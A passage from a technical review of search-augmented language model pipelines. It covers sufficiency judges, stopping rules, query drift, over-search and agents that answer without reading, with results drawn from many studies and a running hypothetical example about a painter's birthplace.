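A pipeline that refused to answer whenever the evidence was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that the stronger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient evidence. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and for others the model already knew the missing fact. They therefore combined a label for whether the evidence was sufficient with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. On HotpotQA, at some settings, Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was more than 10 points higher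 with this method than with confidence alone, but on MuSiQue adding the label did not improve Gemma's accuracy.

### Detecting a gap before the model answers

Relying on the answering model to notice missing evidence works badly, at least for small and mid-sized models. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested 12 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, instructing them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions with insufficient evidence, the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3%. Models that answered fewer of these questions also tended to decline more questions that did have sufficient evidence. Qwen3-14B, for example, answered 40.7% of the insufficient cases but declined 27.0% of the sufficient ones.

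Chen and colleagues instead score the evidence before any model writes an answer. Their scorer, RINSE, combines three measurements. One checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, another whether any passage offers an answer, and the last whether a language model of 1.5 billion parameters treats the passages as sufficient when it reads them together. The total is

score = Σᵣ (*h*ᵣ − *c*ᵣ − *μ*ᵣ) / *σ*ᵣ,

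where *h*ᵣ is the raw result of measurement *r*, *c*ᵣ corrects for the number of passages, and *μ*ᵣ and *σ*ᵣ put the three on a common scale.

RINSE was tested on pairs of evidence sets, one sufficient to answer a question and the other not. In one example, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho and another gives his birth year. Replacing the second with a passage about an award the film won leaves two relevant passages but no answer. RINSE gave the sufficient set the higher score in 83.7% of pairs, averaged over six datasets. A frontier model given the same task scored 78.4%, Self-RAG 74.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a plain yes-or-no prompt 54.0%. Guessing would score 50%.

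Pairs like these can be easier than they look. On HotpotQA, the replacement passage usually shared fewer important words with the question than the original did, and counting these words was enough to pick the right side 94.1% of the time. When Chen and colleagues kept only the pairs that tied on this count, RINSE still scored 77.6%, against 70.9% for the frontier model, so its advantage doesn't depend on this word overlap. But a classifier that never saw the question could also pick the right side of many HotpotQA pairs.

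Methods that use a draft answer to judge whether the evidence is enough did worst when the model could not rely on memory. On NeoQA, a dataset of invented news stories, four such methods scored between 50.3% and 52.0%, while RINSE scored 77.3%. A draft reflects the model's memory as well as the passages, so a fluent draft does not reliably show that the passages were enough.

Choosing the better of two evidence sets is also easier than deciding when to stop a search. A pipeline scores one set at a time and has to compare that score with a fixed threshold, even though typical scores may differ between questions.

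### A judge that names the gap

*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou et al., 2026) builds such a judge into the search loop. The judge is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that reads the question and the sentences gathered so far and returns "sufficient" or "insufficient". If it returns "insufficient", it also lists what is missing, for instance "Edda Voss: birthplace", and the system adds the first item to the question to form the next query. The judge must rely on the gathered text even if it could answer without it. Li and colleagues trained it on 2,804 snapshots of unfinished searches, labeled by GPT-4o-mini.

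On the HotpotQA development set, the judge rejected sufficient evidence more often than it accepted insufficient evidence. Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 6.44% and say that the judge called 31.60% of the sufficient cases insufficient. However, the caption to their results describes these values as percentages of the whole evaluated set, which would make the error rates much higher. In a closely related run, the pipeline had found all the gold pages for 52.7% of questions by the end. If the share was similar here and the caption is right, the judge wrongly accepted about 14% of the insufficient cases (6.44/47.3) and wrongly rejected about 60% of the sufficient ones (31.60/52.7).

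The ground truth is also approximate. Li and colleagues count evidence as sufficient if the system has retrieved every page that the annotators marked. But the judge receives only selected sentences from those pages, which may omit a necessary fact, so some rejections scored as wrong may be correct. Some acceptances scored as wrong may also be correct, because a page the annotators didn't mark may contain the same fact as one they did.

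The judge improved the system's accuracy. With Llama-3-8B generating the answers, exact match on HotpotQA was 43.3% with the trained judge, 39.2% with an untrained one and 27.5% with none. Removing the judge also removes the targeted queries, so the 15.8-point loss doesn't measure the effect of the stop decision alone.

A system can still give a wrong answer after its judge correctly finds the evidence insufficient. One question asked for the national historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. The judge correctly rejected the evidence on all four turns because the search never found the page on the Valhalla Highlands Historic District, the right answer. The system then ran out of turns, had to answer, and named the Cold Spring Historic District, which it had come across while searching.

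### Why one early acceptance matters so much

A judge inside a loop gets many chances to be wrong. If *s*ₜ is its score after search *t* and *θ* is the threshold, the run ends at

*τ*(*θ*) = min{ *t* : *s*ₜ ≥ *θ* },

the first time the score reaches the threshold. A false acceptance is therefore final, whereas after a false rejection the judge can try again.

The earlier formula for grading several passages also applies to rounds. If a judge accepts insufficient evidence 6% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops too early within four rounds of insufficient evidence is 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%. At 14% per round, the chance is about 45%. Questions with more hops go through more rounds with insufficient evidence, so the same judge will stop too early on them more often.

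The true figures are probably lower, because the rounds are not independent. The evidence accumulates from round to round, and a judge that was not misled by the phrase "the Brenning painter" once will probably not be misled by it later. But each search also adds new text that could mislead the judge.

### Stopping Search-R1 early

Luo's experiments on Search-R1 measure how these errors affect answers by varying only the point at which the agent stops searching. The 7-billion-parameter agent, its retriever and its limit of four searches stayed the same.

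Luo first audited 200 HotpotQA questions to see how much better stopping decisions could help. At the start of each run and before each further search, Luo used a separate prompt to get an answer from the evidence gathered so far, without showing that answer to the agent. In 143 of 523 cases (27.3%), the agent searched again although this prompt had already produced the correct answer. After these extra searches, the final answer was still correct on 60 questions but wrong on another ten.

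Those ten questions are the measured loss from over-search. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised exact match on this sample from 46.5% to 51.5%, but that would require already knowing the answers. Further searching may not have caused the error in all ten cases. The separate prompt answers without the agent's earlier reasoning, so its answer could differ from the agent's even on the same evidence. Some of its early correct answers must have come from recall or guesswork, because it scored 18.5% with no search.

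Limiting every question to the same number of searches achieves at most half a point of this gain. The separate prompt scored 34.0% after one search, 43.0% after two, 46.0% after three and 47.0% after four. A fourth search worsens the results on some questions but improves them on slightly more.

#### A better ranking and a worse result

Luo then trained a judge to label each state simply as "stop" or "continue". Its average precision rose from 0.732 to 0.828. This measure shows how well a judge's scores place the states where stopping is right above those where it isn't. Yet exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5%, and the average number of searches from 2.6 to 1.4. (Both scores are well below the 46.5% of the audit, so they should be compared only with each other.)

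The two results are compatible because average precision ignores the threshold. Suppose a run passes through three states and only the last has sufficient evidence. One judge scores the states −3, −1 and 2, and another scores them 0.5, 1 and 6. Both rank the states perfectly, but with a threshold of zero, the first judge correctly stops the run at the third state, while the second stops it at the first state.

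When the judge was also trained to list the missing information, as in S2G-RAG, wrong decisions to stop fell from 99 to 24 and exact match recovered to 35.5%. That is only 1.5 points better than an untrained judge with the same output format, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 4 points. Listing the gaps seems to prevent premature stops, but it did not make the system more accurate than it had been without early stopping.

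#### The test on 800 questions

For the main test, Luo trained the gap-listing judge on 3,009 states from 900 other questions and fixed its threshold in advance, requiring at least 90% of its decisions to stop to be right on a validation set. The judge met this requirement with ten correct decisions out of 11, but on the 800 test questions only 62% of its decisions to stop were right. Ten out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 62% and 98%, so a sample that small could not guarantee 90%.

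Luo counted 27 of the judge's 69 early stops as unsafe because the evidence at that point did not yet produce the correct answer. Only six answers turned wrong, and one turned right.

In return, the system made 77 fewer searches out of 2,081 (3.7%), before counting the compute used to run the judge. It stopped safely on 42 of the 294 questions where it could have. The threshold kept the damage small mainly by making the judge stop rarely. A lower threshold would save more searches, but Luo's binary judge shows how quickly accuracy can fall when a judge stops too readily.

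### Critics that fit one system

SIM-RAG, the system Yang, Rao and Zeng (2025) present in *Knowing You Don't Know*, drafts an answer before checking whether the evidence is enough. A language model writes the answer and a short justification, and a small critic reads both along with the question and the evidence. The critic either accepts the answer or discards it and triggers another search. Yang, Rao and Zeng train the critic on the system's attempts at questions with known answers, labelling each attempt by whether its answer was correct.

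This makes the critic specific to one system, because it learns when that model tends to be right with that retriever. A correct answer from memory counts as a success even if the passages were useless. The critic can work well in settings like the one it was trained in. In Li and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, SIM-RAG reached 32.7% exact match, compared with 28.6% for IRCoT, which has no critic.

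Luo attached the released version of the critic to Search-R1, an unfamiliar system, and tested it on 200 questions. The critic turned eight correct answers wrong and no wrong answers right. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. Luo treats the test as exploratory because the answering model, the runs and the input format all differed from the critic's training. The same differences arise when a developer adds a ready-made critic to an existing pipeline.

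*TASR* (2026) uses a stopping rule instead of a trained critic. The search ends when the model gives the same answer in two consecutive rounds and a calibrated measure of the model's confidence exceeds 0.25. The paper selected this rule from 381 candidates and reports no significant loss of accuracy when applying it to other retrievers and a larger model. A repeated answer shows that the model has settled, which helps avoid pointless searches, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In the bad Voss run, another search about Brenning station would return "1891" again, and the repetition would count in favour of stopping.

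### Judging without acting on the judgement

An agent's judgement of its evidence helps only if the agent acts on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that agents often judge their search results useless but keep querying. The paper tested several prompts to fix this. Telling Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but regardless of how it had judged its results. Stating a budget made the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models answer when the budget ran out, whatever the limit was. Every model did worse when the prompt spelled out the stopping rule than when a program enforced it.

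Agents trained by reinforcement learning may tend to make the opposite mistake. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that, in the SeekBench study, such agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. It also cites work in which models relied on superficial rules, such as the number of turns so far, instead of checking for the decisive fact.

### Answering without reading

Agents that open pages themselves can stop too early in a more basic way, by answering from the search preview of the right page without opening it. Roh and Han (2026) studied this in *Before Reasoning Can Fail* with 12,000 runs, covering 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue under four conditions. The agents used GPT-4o mini, or GPT-5 mini with minimal or medium reasoning effort. Each search returned five short previews, and a separate "read" command opened the full passage.

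Roh and Han sorted the 3,807 wrong answers by what the agent had read. They counted an answer as a failure before reading if the agent opened nothing, answered from a preview, or opened passages that mentioned too few of the names in the question. They counted it as a failure after reading if the agent opened at least one gold passage. With one method of detecting names, 46.5% were failures before reading only, 21.4% were failures after reading only, and between 11% and 13% were both.

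The two-to-one ratio probably overstates how many errors come before reading. The version of MuSiQue used in the experiment did not have complete markings of gold passages, so its errors could seldom be labelled as failures after reading. Based on the reported accuracies, at least 1,551 of the 3,807 wrong answers came from MuSiQue. The simplest failure, giving a wrong answer without opening any passage, can be identified without these markings. At minimal effort, GPT-5 mini failed this way on 9.3% of HotpotQA questions, 15.4% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 51.5% of MuSiQue questions.

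#### Forcing the agent to read

To find out how many of these errors reading would prevent, Roh and Han added a rule called READ-GATE. If the agent tries to answer before opening a passage, the program rejects the answer and tells the agent to read a passage first. The model and the search system stay the same.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Questions answered without reading | Gain on those questions |
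|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.6% | 82.8% | 215 | 14.9 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% | 69.7% | 261 | 19.9 points |
| MuSiQue | 34.2% | 43.6% | 617 | 14.9 points |

These results are for GPT-5 mini at minimal effort, with 1,000 questions per dataset and a language model judging the answers. The gains on questions the agent had answered without reading would alone produce about the whole overall gain of 3.2 to 9.4 points. On MuSiQue, for example, a 14.9-point gain on 617 such questions is about 92 more correct answers, close to the overall increase of 94. Answering without reading is not always a mistake, since the agent was already right on 58.1% of such questions on HotpotQA.

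A stricter prompt reduced the number of answers given without reading but did not bring the same gain in accuracy. Adding the text of the top result to the conversation whenever the agent tried to answer without reading did not bring that gain either. Accuracy changed by −0.1 points on HotpotQA, −7.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and +3.9 on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, the agent got 53 questions wrong with the inserted text that it got right with READ-GATE, and 21 of those wrong answers contained conversational replies. In one case, the agent expressed thanks for the additional context, asked whether it should re-evaluate, and never answered.

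Roh and Han suggest that committing to reading makes a difference in itself. In a further test on 500 MuSiQue questions, READ-GATE gained 8.2 points, while inserting the same text as if the agent had requested it gained 5.2, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. A simpler possible explanation is that a rejected answer keeps the run going. On MuSiQue, the average number of steps rose from 2.9 to 5.0 with READ-GATE and to 3.9 with inserted text, so READ-GATE gave the agent more chances to search again.

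#### When the rule does harm

With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini usually read without being told to, and the rule no longer helped. On 100 questions from each dataset, accuracy did not change on HotpotQA and fell by seven points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and four on MuSiQue. All eight answers that became wrong under the rule on 2WikiMultiHopQA came from runs that reached the ten-step limit, because the forced reads had used up steps that the agent needed. These samples are small, but they suggest that a developer can count how often an agent answers without reading, which requires no labelled data, and add the rule only if the number is high.

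More reasoning does not reliably lead to more reading. GPT-5 mini read more at medium effort, but Gemini 2.5 Flash read less when Roh and Han gave it a 1,024-token thinking budget. The share of questions it answered without reading rose by 5.7 percentage points on HotpotQA, 24.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue, and it lost between 44 and 73 correct answers per 1,000 questions.

### Estimating what another search is worth

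A sufficiency judge looks only at the present evidence. *Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) argues that the decision to stop should instead depend on what further searching would achieve. Suppose an answer from the present evidence would score 0.4. The system should continue if another search would probably raise the score to 0.8, but stop if nothing in the corpus can raise it, even though the evidence is equally insufficient in both cases.

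Stop-RAG therefore estimates two values for each state. The value of stopping is the expected quality of an answer given now. The value of continuing is the quality the system can expect if it searches further and then stops at the best point. To obtain training data, Park and colleagues ran each question for the full ten rounds, generated eight answers after each round, and averaged their F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Early in training, the targets for round *t* are

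value of stopping = *r*ₜ, value of continuing = max(*r*ₜ₊₁, …, *r*₁₀),

where *r*ₜ is the average score after round *t*. Later in training, the method gradually replaces part of the second target with the network's own predictions, which vary less from run to run. In use, the system stops when the value of stopping exceeds the value of continuing by a set margin.

Taking the maximum makes the second target optimistic, because the system may not later recognise the best moment to stop, and because the highest of several noisy averages tends to lie above the true best. Park and colleagues choose the margin using validation questions, which can correct for some of this optimism.

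Stop-RAG compares its stopping method with a fixed ten rounds of retrieval and with a prompt asking the model when to stop, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 test questions per dataset. Exact match on MuSiQue was 34.5% with ten rounds, 34.2% with the prompt and 36.8% with Stop-RAG. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was 64.9% with either alternative and 68.2% with Stop-RAG. On HotpotQA, Stop-RAG led by about a point. With the prompt, the model stopped too early on MuSiQue, after 7.6 rounds on average, and found 64.5% of the gold passages. With Stop-RAG, it continued for 8.6 rounds and found 66.5%.

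The advantage nearly disappeared on CoRAG, a system whose model had been trained to search for a fixed number of rounds. Compared with running all ten rounds, Stop-RAG scored 0.6 points higher on MuSiQue and 0.4 higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 0.3 lower on HotpotQA. With 1,000 questions, differences that small could easily be chance. Park and colleagues suggest that CoRAG's training had made it less sensitive to irrelevant passages, so extra searches did little harm. If so, the value of a good stopping rule depends on how much irrelevant passages affect the model's answers.

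*Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that also uses more than the present evidence. It predicts both the quality of the current answer and whether the latest round was useful, and stops when both predictions are clearly good. If the predictions turn bad after a promising round, it stops and returns the answer from that round. This could save questions like the ten that Search-R1 lost by continuing to search, provided the system can tell which of its answers was right.

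Looking ahead was not enough by itself in Park and colleagues' experiments. They also trained a version of Stop-RAG that learned only whether stopping or continuing was better in each state, and not by how much. It scored 33.3% on MuSiQue, below the 34.5% of the pipeline that never stopped early. A yes-or-no label gives the same weight to a state where stopping would ruin the answer as to one where it would hardly matter, so training on such labels doesn't make a judge more careful in the first.

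## Searching again with a rewritten query

When the evidence is insufficient, a language model usually writes a new query. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that does only this job. The model receives the original question, a list of sub-questions with the answers found so far, and the earlier queries with summaries of their results. If a sub-answer is unknown or unclear, the model writes a query for the missing information. It may add sub-questions, but it must avoid queries that resemble earlier ones.

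In the bad run on the Voss question, the rewriting goes like this:

1. The model reads the question and the museum page.
2. It concludes that Voss was born in Brenning.
3. It compares this conclusion with the question and finds that only the station's opening year is missing.
4. It replaces "the town where the painter Edda Voss was born" with "Brenning" and asks when Brenning station opened.

The error enters at step 2, and step 4 hides it. The retriever receives only the query, which no longer mentions Voss or a birthplace, so pages about Brenning station are correct results for it. Instructions like those above also make another search for Voss's birthplace unlikely, because "Brenning" is a definite answer that seems to settle the sub-question, and the new search would resemble an earlier query.

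Search-R1 has no separate query writer, but it makes the same substitution in its own reasoning. Tian, Fang and colleagues show a run on the question "who will take the throne after the queen dies?" in *Am I on the Right Track?* The model first searched for the question unchanged. It then assumed that the queen was Elizabeth II, searched for her heir apparent, and correctly answered Charles. If it had assumed that the question meant the queen of Denmark, the second query would have been just as clear, but the results would have named a different heir.

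*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes a run that went wrong in this way. The question gave several clues to a US state and asked for its state bird. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. The agent, built on GLM 5.1, took this to allow a place outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted every remaining clue to fit it. It answered "Himalayan Monal", but the state was Idaho and the bird was the Mountain Bluebird. Kimi K2.6 found the right answer with almost the same number of searches (37 against 38) by listing candidate states and checking each one.

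A rewrite can also change the question without adding a false fact. In an example from *Fishing for Answers* (2025), a user who left a company three years ago asks whether they can still recover housing fund contributions. The model searches for time limits on withdrawals after resignation, which is a different procedure, and retrieves the wrong rules.

### Query drift before language models

Search researchers knew this problem long before language models. In pseudo-relevance feedback, a search engine runs the user's query, assumes that the top few results are relevant, adds words from them to the query, and searches again. A classic version represents the query and each document as a list of word weights and computes

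*q*′ = *αq* + (*β*/*k*)(*d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ),

where *q* is the original query, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the top *k* results, and *α* and *β* set the balance between them. This often helps, because relevant pages use words that the user didn't think of. But if the top results are about something else, their words pull the query towards that subject, and the second search returns more of the same. Researchers call this query drift. If most of the top results for "Edda Voss born" describe her studio in Brenning, the new query gives weight to "Brenning" and "studio", and the biography that mentions Halmer may fall down the ranking.

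This formula always gives the original words some weight, so "Voss" stays in the query. A language model can drop them entirely, as it did in step 4, but it can also read the results and ignore the bad ones, while the formula uses the top *k* results whatever they contain.

FLARE (2023) takes its queries from the model's own writing instead. The model drafts its next sentence, and if every word has a high enough probability, the system keeps the sentence without searching. Otherwise the system searches with the draft, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. Because the low-probability words may be wrong, FLARE either removes them from the query or replaces the query with a question that they would answer. Suppose the draft is "Edda Voss was born in Brenning" and the model gives "Brenning" a low probability. The system then searches for "Edda Voss was born in", or asks where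 she was born. This keeps an error out of the query only if the model gave it a low probability. If Brenning is the wrong town but has a high probability, the system either doesn't search or, when another word triggers a search, leaves Brenning in the query.

### How present agents write queries

Current agents write queries freely as part of their reasoning and use neither method. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When these systems searched, the median number of queries per user message ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Claude sent one query at a time, while the others sent several in parallel. In later rounds of searching, more of the words in the queries came from earlier search results. A small but growing share appeared in neither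 the conversation nor the results, so it probably came from the model's own knowledge.

The queries also became more specific each round, adding exact dates, places and names. This is useful if the agent has the right town, but if it has settled on Brenning, more detail about Brenning won't lead it to Halmer.

Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, found a similar pattern in 14.44 million searches that outside agents sent to a research search service in 2025. On average, 54% of the new words in a rewritten query had appeared in earlier results, and 78% when the rewrite narrowed the query, though the agents did not necessarily take the words from those results. Only 9% of rewrites broadened the query, which is one way to recover from a wrong assumption, while 32% nearly repeated the previous query. The logs don't record whether the agents' final answers were right,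 so they cannot show which rewrites did harm.

Repeated searches with similar queries return fewer and fewer new documents. *ITER* (2026) examines 26,482 runs of Tongyi DeepResearch, in which each search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new on the second search, and only 3.9 from the eighth search onwards. Some agents do change their queries when the results are poor. In exploratory tests, *DeepStress* (2026) finds that less trustworthy documents led some agents to ask for official or reliable sources, while others hardly changed their queries.

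### Better retrievers, and predicting whether a query worked

Tian and colleagues tested how much the retriever matters by changing it while keeping each agent the same. They ran Search-R1 and a similar agent, R1-Searcher, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. They compared BM25, a standard keyword search; MonoT5, which reorders BM25's top 20 results; and E5, which searches by meaning.

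| Retriever | Search-R1, exact match | Search-R1, rounds | R1-Searcher, exact match | R1-Searcher, rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 33.9% | 2.52 | 20.9% | 2.20 |
| BM25 with MonoT5 | 38.7% | 2.19 | 23.1% | 2.03 |
| E5 | 48.4% | 2.00 | 30.8% | 1.99 |

Better retrievers improved the answers and shortened the runs, although switching R1-Searcher from MonoT5 to E5 added nearly eight points and saved almost no rounds. E5 may also have had an advantage because the original work on both agents used it.

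Logs from *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) show shorter runs on other questions too. On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 made about 21,700 searches with BM25 and 18,400 when another model reordered the results.

Tian and colleagues then tested whether a system could detect that a query had worked by using query performance prediction, which estimates the quality of search results without human relevance labels. Simple predictors include the matching score of the top passage and how widely the scores of the top 100 passages vary. Tian and colleagues compared the prediction for each run's first query with the F1 score of its final answer. The correlations were all positive but weak, from 0.01 to 0.25, where 1 would mean that the predictions and the F1 scores ranked the runs identically. For Search-R1 with E5, the correlations for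 the four predictors were between 0.19 and 0.25.

These predictors are badly suited to detecting drift, because they measure how well the results fit the agent's query. For example, the question "chris cornell she's going to change the world" asked for the Chris Cornell song with that lyric, which is "Can't Change Me". Search-R1 first searched for the exact question, then dropped the singer's name. A third search returned pages about a song called "Changed the World", and the agent answered "Eric Clapton". The top passage scored 0.837 on the first search, 0.787 on the second and 0.851 on the third, so the score was highest after the subject had changed. In a run that correctly answered a question about basketball, both searches scored about 0.93. The score may therefore help flag unclear questions, but a clear query about Brenning station would probably score well.

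Predicted quality also tended to fall from round to round, partly because easy questions end early and leave mostly hard ones in the later averages. The same problem affects the link that Tian and colleagues found between long runs and wrong answers for both agents.

Liu and Zhu controlled for question difficulty by running six agents on the same 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard searches with human relevance labels. The share of gold documents the agents found ranged from 52.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 78.7% for GLM 5.1. All the agents used the same retriever, so the difference had to come from their queries.

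On 366 questions where some agents found gold evidence and others did not, those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. More searching did not make up for poor queries. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of all the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Liu and Zhu attribute long searches mainly to agents continuing to look because they have not found the answer.

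### Searching when no search can help

Every question in BrowseComp-Plus has an answer, as did the 200 in Luo's audit, where continuing to search cost Search-R1 ten correct answers. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, also tested questions that no query can resolve. Their benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 594 answerable and 594 unanswerable questions, matched for length and subject. The unanswerable ones are of three kinds:

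- **Answer unknown** (146 questions), such as who won the 2030 football World Cup.
- **False premise** (192), such as how many eggs tigers lay.
- **Underspecified context** (256), such as the capital of Georgia, which could mean the country or the US state.

The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which includes admitting uncertainty, asking for clarification or pointing out the false premise. Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search. With search, a model could query a Wikipedia index up to ten times and got three passages each time. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions.

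| Model | Correct answers, without → with search | Correct abstentions, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% → 71.7% | 53.5% → 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% → 73.2% | 52.3% → 49.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% → 72.5% | 50.0% → 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7% → 72.1% | 52.8% → 52.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2% → 72.8% | 53.3% → 51.2% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% → 54.2% | 60.8% → 27.5% |
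| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3% → 64.2% | 53.5% → 49.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% → 71.3% | 52.0% → 48.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.1% → 67.5% | 54.1% → 53.2% |

Xie and colleagues report that search raised answer accuracy by 24.0% and lowered abstention accuracy by 12.8%. These are relative changes; the averages rose by 13.3 percentage points and fell by 7.0. Most of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Across the other eight models, correct abstentions fell by only about 2.5 points on average, while correct answers rose by 12.6. Search therefore harmed abstention in some models, but for most the harm was much smaller than the 12.8% figure suggests.

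In some failures, the search supplied context that the user had left out. Without search, Llama-3.2-3B responded to "Who was playing when the shooting started?" by saying that there had been many shootings and asking which one the user meant. After one search, it described an attack at a nightclub in Ohio and named the band on stage.

#### Noise and negative evidence

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of poor retrieval on six of the models by replacing Wikipedia with C5, a noisy collection of web pages from which they had removed Wikipedia's content. The cost per correct response rose 3.6-fold, answer accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.1%, and abstention accuracy stayed at about 50%. With live web search, answer accuracy was 72.3% and abstention accuracy was 46.5%.

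Whether the models abstained depended heavily on which documents the search returned. A judge model classed a document as negative evidence if it suggested that the question had no answer, and as positive if it seemed to support an answer. On unanswerable questions, the models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when the search returned only positive documents and 89% to 99% of the time when it returned only negative ones. But negative documents made up only 13% to 22% of the results for these questions, since people write far more about what is known than about gaps in knowledge.

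This comparison doesn't prove that the negative documents caused the abstentions, because questions that bring up such documents may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. To test the effect, Xie and colleagues wrote ten negative documents for each question and added them to the collection. Abstention accuracy rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the new documents often ranked too low for the search to return them. Showing the model examples of good abstentions worked better. It raised abstention accuracy from 50.2% to 63.4%, though answer accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

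#### Earlier turns in a conversation

Xie and colleagues also placed the test question at the end of conversations of up to nine turns, using only GPT-4o-mini. When the earlier questions all had answers, the model abstained less often on the last one as the conversation grew longer. When none of them did, its abstention accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. They call this a snowball effect, but the model seems to be continuing a pattern of answering or abstaining rather than making one wrong answer because of another. Cost also rose with length in every kind of conversation, partly because the model had more text to read.

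#### Tokens Per Correctness

To measure cost, Xie and colleagues divide the total spent on all questions by the number of correct responses, counting correct abstentions:

TPC = Σ(*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) / number correct.

For each question, *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* is the number it reads, and *s* is the number of searches. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. Reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, and a search costs as much as writing 500 tokens.

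Suppose a model answers ten questions without search, reading 100 tokens and writing 200 for each. Each question adds 200 + 25 = 225 to the total, so if five responses are correct, TPC is 2,250/5 = 450. With one search per question, the model reads 700 tokens and still writes 200, so each question adds 200 + 175 + 500 = 875. If seven responses are correct, TPC is 8,750/7 = 1,250.

TPC has nearly tripled, although the searches produced two more correct responses. Xie and colleagues treat a rising TPC as a sign of over-search, but here it only shows that the extra correct responses took more tokens than the earlier ones, at 3,250 each. Whether that is too many depends on the use. Counting a search as 500 tokens also seems too low. Xie and colleagues cite prices of $0.60 per million tokens written and $5 per thousand searches, which make one search equivalent to about 8,300 tokens. With that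 figure, TPC in the example would be about 12,400.

Comparing accuracy with resource use gives clearer evidence of over-search. Xie and colleagues let o4-mini use its own search tool with different limits. Overall accuracy was 57.4% with no search, 59.9% with at most one, 60.9% with at most three and 60.1% with at most 19. Raising the limit from three to 19 nearly doubled the resources used per correct response (TPC), from 4,661 to 9,120, without improving accuracy. In another test, they cut short the runs that had ended correctly to see how few searches were needed. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question, but 0.36 would have been enough, so they made about one unnecessary search for every four correct responses.

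### Measuring drift

Surveys often present query drift as an established cause of failure. Mishra and colleagues warn that an agent's queries can gradually drift from what the user wanted. They also describe a loop in which a false claim enters a query, the search returns passages that seem to confirm it, and the model becomes more confident. The bad Voss run shows that this loop can happen, but their survey doesn't measure how often it does.

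The usual measurement is the distance in meaning between the first and last queries of a run, calculated as one minus their cosine similarity. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, used it on three research agents after removing details from users' questions. With less detailed questions, the queries moved further from the first query and contained more words that came from neither the question nor the results. The final reports covered less of what users had asked for in the complete questions. For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before, so a report can have good citations and still answer a different question.

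A query's distance from the first query doesn't show whether the search has gone wrong, because multi-hop questions require the queries to change subject. For example, "Halmer station opening year" and "Brenning station opening year" are probably about equally far from the first query, "Edda Voss painter birthplace", but only one of them is right.

Liu and Zhu come closer by using relevance labels. In five of the six agents, more than half of the failures were runs that never retrieved a gold document. Of each agent's runs that never retrieved one, 55% to 67% found no document on the right topic. Based on their combined figures, such runs made up 26% to 43% of each agent's failures. This still isn't a rate of drift, because an agent that never found the right topic may have started in the wrong place. An agent can also find a relevant page and drift afterwards, as in the Voss example.

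A direct measurement would require knowing what each query should have looked for. MuSiQue provides some of this information through the answers to its single-hop questions. An annotator could mark the first query that searches for the wrong entity or drops a condition, and record whether a false fact or a faulty rewrite caused the error. The two causes need separate counts because a false fact in memory does not automatically lead to a wrong search. In experiments that plant a false fact in the evidence, for example, the fact rarely appears in later queries.

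The experimenter would then return to that point in the run, replace the query with a correct one, and let the same agent continue. In the notation used for recovery, the harm from the bad query at step *t* is

Pr[ correct | do(right query, *t*) ] − Pr[ correct | do(actual query, *t*) ].

Both versions would need several runs, since agents vary between attempts. If the false fact stays in the agent's notes, the agent may also return to Brenning on the next search, so a third version should correct both the notes and the query.

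## Revising an answer after self-critique

After drafting an answer, a pipeline can have a model criticise the draft and write a new one. In some pipelines, the model revises using only the question, the draft and the passages already found, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Other pipelines search again if the critique is unfavourable, and the model then answers with new passages.

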